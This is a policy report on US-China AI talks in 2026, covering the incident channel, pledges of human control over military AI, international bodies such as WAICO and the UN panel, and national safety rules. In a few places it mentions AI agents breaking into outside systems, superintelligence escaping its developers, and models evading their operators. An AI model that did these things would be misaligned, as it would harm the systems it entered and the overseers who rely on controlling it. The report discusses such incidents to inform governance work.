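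Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already said so, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit also records a broader agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have since used when objecting to American restrictions. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

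The first meeting of the dialogue took place in the United States in September, a few days before Xi came to Washington. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as part of the trade talks, then in their eighth round. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead those talks, also led this meeting, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

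The Washington summit ended on 26 September with a written statement from each government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese statement, which said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House used nearly the same words, as Stan (2026) shows in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept using "AI".

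CBS News reported that each side also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

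Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found that neither government had included this in any written statement after the talks.

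The Chinese version is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both. In Xinhua's words, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. A Chinese official could therefore deny having accepted a military rule without contradicting anything Beijing has published.

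Even as Bessent describes it, the rule is loose. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, a general could leave every strike to software and still meet the requirement for human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

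Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, which would add to the pressure. Liao also said that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, and he wanted governments to do that first.

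Trump's own account was no more precise. He told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times story, reports that he later spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

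### What is on paper and what is working

| Commitment | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Affirmed by Biden and Xi | No published way to check it |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Statements from both governments | One meeting, in September; a second due on 27 November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements from both governments | No sign that it is working |
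| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent's account | No text or definitions |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's stated expectation | A topic for the dialogue |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | No definitions |

UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the second meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. No report that it took place seems to have appeared by 5 December, which may mean that it was delayed or that it was a technical session neither side wanted to publicise. Delay seems slightly more likely, because Chinese state media quickly reported the September meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) came out on 21 September, before the summit had begun.

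As for the channel, VOA noted in mid-November that Bessent had described it without saying whether it was operational.

### How an incident channel would work

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". In a missile crisis, however, both governments already know that something is wrong, whereas the first people to notice an AI incident may be engineers at a private company, and they may take some time to do so. Their warning has to reach their own government before it can reach the other one.

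The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would therefore need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities understand the most advanced systems while governments have the authority to handle a crisis.

The two governments would then need to decide which incidents are serious enough to qualify. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. At the talks before the Washington summit, according to Stan, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

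The choice of trigger could decide whether an incident is reported. OpenAI's agents did little damage when they broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. If they had entered a Chinese company's network in the same way, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice to Beijing. Chan's might not have, although this is the kind of event that made people want a channel. A low threshold would produce many notices about minor events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

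Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would send serious cases, such as one that affects nuclear command systems, quickly to the two leaders. Xiao wants to start more simply, with a named emergency contact in each relevant agency, and build a crisis mechanism from there.

A government that receives a notice can search its networks for the intruder, isolate the affected machines and, most importantly, hold back from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

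A notice helps only as far as the other side believes it. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese electricity network, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington reports every accident and also passes off one attack in five as an accident, a notice lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability that the break-in was an attack from 50% to 17%. If Washington passes off four attacks in five as accidents, a notice lowers that estimate only to 44%.

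With the channel in place, Beijing can also draw conclusions when no notice comes. Suppose Washington still disguises one attack in five as an accident, but only half of the accidents lead to a notice because companies don't tell their government about the rest. If no notice comes, Beijing should raise its estimate of an attack from 50% to 62%. The numbers are only illustrative, but with poor reporting, an undeclared accident could be more dangerous than it would be with no channel at all. The domestic reporting rule should therefore come first.

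Governments would also have to decide how much to reveal. A useful notice explains how the agent got in, which may expose a weakness in American software or in the company's model. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Arms inspections raise the same problem, though a notice reveals much less than an inspector would see in a data centre.

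### What the American government has ruled out

Besides refusing to slow down, Trump refused in September to share technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he urged care about AI's "bad elements". These positions leave room for the two governments to exchange warnings and advice, but very little for a treaty with inspectors.

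The administration also tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the presidents met and eleven days before the dialogue was due. In September Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 1 December with a list of American measures that it said departed from the leaders' consensus. The list in UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* includes the limits on renting computing power abroad and the Treasury's sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

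Three days later, Guo Jiakun accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). As reported, neither protest included a threat to leave the AI dialogue.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, which may help explain both its friction and its survival. The trade talks provide a regular meeting and senior leaders who already know each other. They also cover tariffs and chips, so either side can delay progress on one issue to gain something on another. To avoid this, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks. The talks would cover only shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They would also send technical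 experts along with senior officials, citing the stalled Geneva meeting as a warning about who should attend.

This would make the dialogue easier to manage, but it would exclude the subject about which Beijing complains most.

### What China wants

When Xiao wrote in early September, Beijing had not published an agenda for the dialogue, which Xiao thought was a mistake because it let the United States shape much of the discussion. More detail came after the Washington summit in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post drew on people involved in the talks, including someone on the Chinese negotiating side, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

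The post set out three directions for the talks:

- **Shared definitions:** the two sides should agree what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control.
- **Rules for reporting incidents:** they should settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.
- **Wider participation:** China should take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries should have a voice.

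The first two fit what Bessent described. The reporting rules would go further than anything the White House has announced, because there would be consequences for failing to report. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notices nobody would build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. The third conflicts directly with Kratsios' warning about global governance.

The post also reports a conversation with Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who said federal cooperation might be slow but California could go first. This suggests that Chinese commentators are also looking for partners outside the White House.

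Xiao would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could agree which critical infrastructure to protect, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI cyber operations that neither would carry out. A joint technical group could then compare methods of testing models and classifying risks. Xiao also wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree without fear of trouble with visas or employers. Tsinghua's security institute, CISS, has already held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue with Brookings since 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These talks continued through the two years when there were no official ones.

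In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Testing before release was also on Bessent's list, which makes it one of the more promising subjects.

Chinese officials also want fewer restrictions. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told visiting American political representatives that the two countries should cooperate more on technology and AI and treat fewer issues as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report. The Commerce Ministry made the same point more angrily in its December list. Beijing also benefits simply from holding talks in which it is treated as an equal. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Trump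 told American reporters the opposite, that China wanted to talk because it was behind.

These Chinese proposals offer little support for Trump's claim that Beijing wants to stop American progress. Neither Xiao nor the Yuyuan Tantian post proposes a slowdown, though a government that wanted one might not say so in public. There is also some evidence that Beijing is genuinely concerned about safety. Xi devoted one of the four parts of a major speech in Shanghai in July to safety, and A News reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. The controls would be better evidence than the speech because they would restrict China's own companies, but so far they are only a proposal.

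The proposals are about managing AI that both countries keep building. Chinese concern about hacking and accidents doesn't show that China would accept a halt.

### How far the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the Washington summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chan is just as doubtful about a large agreement and told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead helps the talks, because it makes Trump comfortable approving them.

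McGuire and Chan can both be right. Washington may be willing to talk if it thinks its lead is safe, while Beijing will be unwilling to stop if it thinks it can close the gap. In that case, the talks could continue for years without getting any closer to a halt.

Others see the talks as a foundation for later progress. Sisson expects no breakthrough soon but thinks that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that working-level and military contacts could keep the relationship stable for longer than a friendship between two presidents could. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

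The record gives limited reason for optimism. The Geneva meeting of 2024 also looked like a first step, but a change of government followed and there was no second meeting. The 2026 dialogue has stronger support, since two presidents have endorsed it in writing and both governments have committed to a specific mechanism. If officials staffed the channel and used it once, later governments would find it harder to let it lapse than to let a series of meetings lapse.

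A working channel could keep an accident from turning into a war between great powers, but it would help much less if a superintelligence escaped its developers, because the warning might arrive too late for anyone to act. The channel would be more valuable as preparation for a halt or for agreed red lines. Shared definitions of "major risk" and "loss of control" would help with both, and the two governments could write them without promising to stop anything.

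Trump has said that Xi will come to the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year and another chance to say who will respond on the channel. The American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

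## International bodies and coalitions of other states

The United States and China can talk about AI without the other 190 or so governments, but those governments would share the consequences of a catastrophe. They have tried to influence the two countries through summits, the United Nations and new organisations. Some researchers want them to go further and act without the United States and China.

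### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended, and 28 countries signed a declaration that acknowledged serious risks and promised policies to deal with them but set no limit on any model. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, argues that the practical gains came from companies, which promised to tie their precautions to the capabilities of their models. Companies made firmer promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and by early 2025 all the major Western developers had published safety frameworks, though DeepSeek had not. Mowshowitz saw no practical barrier to Microsoft's managers working around the company's framework.

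The Paris summit of February 2025 had a different purpose. Its hosts called it an "action" summit, and its final statement covered market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity but hardly mentioned catastrophic risks. China signed the statement, but Britain and the United States refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Mowshowitz says the American delegation had itself demanded that the statement leave out safety, then rejected it over its language on inclusion.

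India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. At the same summit, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI altogether. The United States could take both positions because every commitment in the declaration was voluntary.

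### What exists at the end of 2026

| Body | Members | What it can do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish reports | Voted against it | Voted for it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to every government | Hold discussions | Role unclear | Chinese experts spoke |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Launched by nine countries and the EU | Share tests and methods | Founding member | Not a founding member |
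| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | Coordinate standards, training and projects | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | 128 treaty parties | Draft a text that every party accepts | Resisted binding rules | Backed or was open to a new protocol |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members serve three-year terms, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour (Euronews, 2026).

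The panel's first report, published in July, warned that governments could still establish effective oversight but might not be able to for much longer. It also found that two countries hold about 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, with around three-quarters in the United States, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). The panel can inform governments about this concentration but has no power to change it.

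Five days later the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, with an equal seat for every government. Its organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. This suggests that the rest of the world may not demand limits on frontier AI, since many governments mainly want a share of it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with calls for an inclusive system of governance, but mentions no binding result. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. By then, at Epoch AI's estimated rate, the computing power of the AI chips sold each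 quarter will have roughly doubled.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, concludes that neither UN body can lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, concluded a treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024, but no state had ratified it when Magliveras wrote in August 2026.

The network of national safety institutes grew out of the Seoul summit. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which gives them more technical knowledge than any other body in the table. They can't order a developer to give them access to a model or stop a release, and they mostly depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Chatham House notes that Britain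 gave its institute, one of the best funded, £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. China is not a member, so the network also covers only one side of the race.

#### China's organisation

China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Nine more had joined within a month. No EU country or member of the G7 group of rich democracies has joined, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

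WAICO's agreement covers only civilian AI. Members will share technology, coordinate standards and national strategies, and "collectively address" risks. Each state has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so 18 of the 38 could pass a decision. Magliveras thinks the council could adopt binding rules this way without a new treaty, but a member that broke one would face consultations. Anna Sytnik, a Russian expert on the BRICS group of countries, points out in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that the agreement provides no compulsory arbitration and no permanent independent scientific body.

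China is also unlikely to sponsor strict limits. In a position paper for a UN meeting on cyber security in July, it said that all countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). Inspections of a country's training runs would challenge that right.

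WAICO has barely started. Its agreement needs only three ratifications in total to come into force. China ratified it in November (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*), and a Russian decree approving it took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru, 2026, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). It is unclear whether a third state has followed. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models, and wanted members to counter the military use of AI (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). WAICO can help with access, but its agreement excludes military matters.

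#### The talks on autonomous weapons

The weapons talks come closest to producing law, although they concern machines that select and attack targets, not the training of frontier models. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. Before its November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules on these weapons. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

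*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the "protocol" had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates saw a version that kept the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports the account. Under it, states will elaborate an instrument "by consensus", so Russia or the United States can still block anything binding.

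China was not the main obstacle to a new protocol. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which relays the Guardian, lists China among the states that supported one or were open to it. It reports that more than 100 states wanted new law, while South Korea, Japan and Turkey were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The American delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had just discussed human control over such weapons, but still declined a treaty.

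### A coalition without the two leaders

If the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, other governments could start without them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. It recommends that other governments build the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later. It also recommends that no one develop artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable, but it doesn't explain how states without frontier developers could bring this about.

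*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) is probably the most detailed plan for such a coalition. It doesn't assume that either superpower takes part at first. Members would use trade restrictions to make staying outside costly, and the pressure would grow as more states joined, until it reached the superpowers.

The coalition's main strength would be its position in the chip supply chain. Besides Taiwan, the home of TSMC, it could include the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If all three stopped deliveries, American developers would be limited to roughly the chips they already own. Europe would also contribute a large market, although Chatham House finds that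 the EU's rules have not yet spread abroad as Brussels hoped. Britain hosts Google DeepMind and its researchers. Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil could allow new data centres only on the condition that inspectors can enter them.

In the worked example of two racing states, when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 10), a state expects a payoff of 6 if it races while its rival pauses, and 4 if both pause. A coalition that imposed a loss of more than 2 on any racer would therefore make a mutual pause stable. The loss would have to exceed 3.25 to make pausing the better choice even when the rival races. These losses are about a fifth to a third of the value of winning, and the coalition would not need AI of its own to impose them.

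But the penalty for racing must fall on both rivals. Suppose the coalition's chip controls reduced the United States' payoff from racing by 4 but left China's unchanged, because China already buys few advanced chips and is building its own industry. China would keep racing, and the United States would do better to pause, with an expected payoff of −2. An American government that foresaw this would try to stop the coalition from forming.

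The United States could put pressure on a coalition of other states. ASML's machines contain American parts, the leading AI chips are American designs, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Since late 2025, Washington has also organised much of the supply chain into its own group, Pax Silica. The EU has joined it, and according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), China has also invited the European Commission to join WAICO. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. In August Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both, and Sytnik writes that countries that do so could lose their place in Pax Silica. States under this kind of pressure will find it hard to form a third group that both the United States and China dislike.

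Most of these states may not want to put pressure on the United States. Chatham House finds that middle powers are anxious about access to frontier technology, and that this has reduced their appetite for strict rules. A government that cut off chips to the United States would probably lose access to American models, cloud services and investment at once, while every other country would share the reduction in risk. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concede that avoiding the worst risks will probably need cooperation between all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced companies.

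A coalition of other states can prepare an agreement even if it cannot impose one. Ireland began campaigning at the UN against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution in 1961. The superpowers negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted it, but by then the idea was familiar and had wide support. Middle powers could do similar work on AI by paying for verification equipment, training inspectors from countries that neither the United States nor China regards as an enemy, and drafting definitions in advance. Each of these would shorten the delay if a crisis made Washington and Beijing want an agreement.

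A treaty without the leaders can also have some effect. When the weapons convention failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, Canada and others negotiated a ban outside it, and more than 160 states have joined. The United States, Russia and China never did. Løvold thinks states serious about AI weapons must now follow the same route. This route suits weapons that many armies might buy, because each state that signs means one fewer potential user. But almost no state outside the two leaders could build a frontier model today, so a ban on frontier models that only other states signed would stop very little.

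### A laboratory on the model of CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members fund it roughly in proportion to national income, and it publishes its results and does no military work. Proposals for an AI version differ over whether it would replace other frontier developers or work alongside them.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This would end the race. But the consortium needs everything a negotiated halt needs, including inspections and the consent of the United States and China, and the two countries would also have to agree on who controlled the AI it developed. Other states that could build such a laboratory without them could not enforce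 the moratorium.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed blueprint for the second kind in January 2025. It described a European-led laboratory, open to like-minded partners, that would develop trustworthy AI and cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, and the laboratory's annual budget would be 2–3% of that. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single training run for a future frontier model could cost $100 billion, more than twice the laboratory's three-year budget.

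Money is only part of the difficulty. Physicists could share CERN's discoveries because no government expected a new particle to give it power over the others. If an international AI laboratory caught up with the frontier, each member would want to keep the results from its own rivals. The laboratory would also add a competitor to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum enmity and µ = 1, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The people running a careful public laboratory might feel less enmity than the model assumes, but governments would have spent tens of billions on it and would expect results.

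A smaller laboratory that did not try to match the leaders would avoid most of these problems. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so researchers could study how to control fairly capable systems without paying to train them. They could also build and attack verification equipment in the open, so that American and Chinese engineers could each satisfy themselves that it had no back doors. The members' leverage would be their talent and neutral ground. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, when Western and Soviet governments shared little else. The laboratory's work would make a later agreement easier to check, but would not by itself restrain anyone.

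### Rivalry or weakness

None of these bodies ever had the power to limit the leading states, so rivalry between the United States and China did not take it away. The United States was already restricting chip sales to China when both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, so rivalry didn't prevent that agreement, which required neither country to slow down. The UN panel was set up to publish reports. The weapons talks, now in their fourteenth year, failed in November mainly because their rules give Russia and the United States a veto.

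Rivalry has done more damage to the bodies' prospects. After Bletchley, it was reasonable to hope that states would be asked for firmer commitments at each summit. After Paris that was hard to believe, although Vance's speech shows at least as much hostility to regulation as fear of China. The division of states into Pax Silica and WAICO is clearer evidence of this damage, since it discourages the kind of independent coalition that Amadori and colleagues describe.

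A coalition including Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea is the only option here with real power, as long as those countries remain indispensable to making advanced chips. It is very doubtful that they would use that power against the United States, so the option looks politically closed for now. It could close permanently if China learned to make advanced chips itself, because the coalition could then pressure only the United States. Governments could fund the preparatory work on inspectors, equipment and definitions now, without the consent of the United States or China.

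## National rules made in parallel

A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a treaty, a coalition or its rival's consent. If the United States and China fear the same dangers, each could restrain its own developers for its own reasons. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "AI safety in parallel". He made the case in July, two months before the first meeting of the new dialogue.

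### The case for acting separately

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and treats them as a bonus. The most important decisions would happen inside each country, where leaders follow national and political self-interest. Talks could still help the two sides improve each other's methods, such as tests for whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. Each could also learn how seriously the other takes a danger. Without that knowledge, leaders on both sides will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

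This doesn't depend on trust. American officials can't believe that China is testing for some danger just because a Chinese official claims it, but Sheehan argues that a technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the danger.

Sharing safety methods may also make a rival's AI more capable. Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The worked example of two racing states supports this. If C, the loss in a catastrophe, is 10, and a shared technique lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20% when both race, each state gains from sharing it, even if its own chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%.

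Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer of safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that adopted them as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly. The actual dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it will be hard to keep safety measures separate from chip controls.

### Where caution pays whatever the rival does

Parallel rules work only if a state gains from its own caution even when its rival shows none. In the worked example, pausing passes this test only if C is above 75.

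A smaller precaution can pass the test much more easily. Suppose both states race, and one adopts a testing rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and its own chance of winning by two. Its expected payoff changes from 0.75 × 5 − 0.25C to 0.76 × 4.8 − 0.24C, which is higher if C is above about 10. The threshold is the same if the rival also adopts the rule. Two states with C at 15 would therefore both adopt the rule, even though they would be in a prisoner's dilemma over pausing.

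The rule has to reduce the danger to the state that adopts it. If the catastrophe would come from the rival's AI anyway, the state pays the cost and gets nothing back, however large C is. The dangers divide roughly as follows:

| Danger | Does a state gain by acting alone? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals misuse its companies' models | Yes | They can switch to foreign or open-weight models |
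| An accident at home, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital | Yes | Foreign agents can cause accidents too |
| Thieves steal a model | Yes, because security also protects its lead | Good security is expensive |
| Its own weapons attack without orders | Partly | Waiting for a human may lose a battle |
| A developer loses control of superintelligence | Only while its lead lasts | A rival may build the same system |
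| A rival gains a decisive strategic advantage | No | Slowing down makes this more likely |

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, divides the options in a similar way in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Amir thinks a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, whereas crisis communication and human control over lethal force benefit each side whatever the other does. A military whose systems escalate without permission does endanger itself first. But human control can also put a military at a disadvantage if its enemy's machines fire faster because they don't wait for approval. Neither state can set up a crisis channel alone, either.

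### How much the rules overlap

The GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by a Geneva security policy centre, finds four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. It finds the least agreement about the last. The main rules are:

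| Rules | What they ask of developers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents, including stolen models and loss of control | State law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report incidents within about 72 hours | State law |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | EU law |
| China's regulations | Register and test models, label AI-generated content | Binding |
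| China's frontier frameworks and standards | Test for extreme risks before release, report serious incidents quickly | Mostly standards and voluntary frameworks |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Give the government early access to the most capable models | Voluntary |

Several of these texts also refer to similar amounts of training compute. South Korea's law uses about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, and a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for models near that level. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold.

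National rules with the same compute threshold may not cover comparable models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴. A Chinese rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed one of the country's best models in January 2026. Newer Chinese models may be larger, but followers can match a leader with less compute. US and Chinese regulators would therefore need to test models' capabilities as well as measure their training compute.

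Countries also began regulating AI out of different worries. China's early regulations protected its control over online information. Sheehan reports that regulators have since applied the same tools to companion chatbots and have begun to apply them to AI agents. Over four years China built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing its companies, which suggests that the burden of registration and testing is small enough for a state to adopt them alone.

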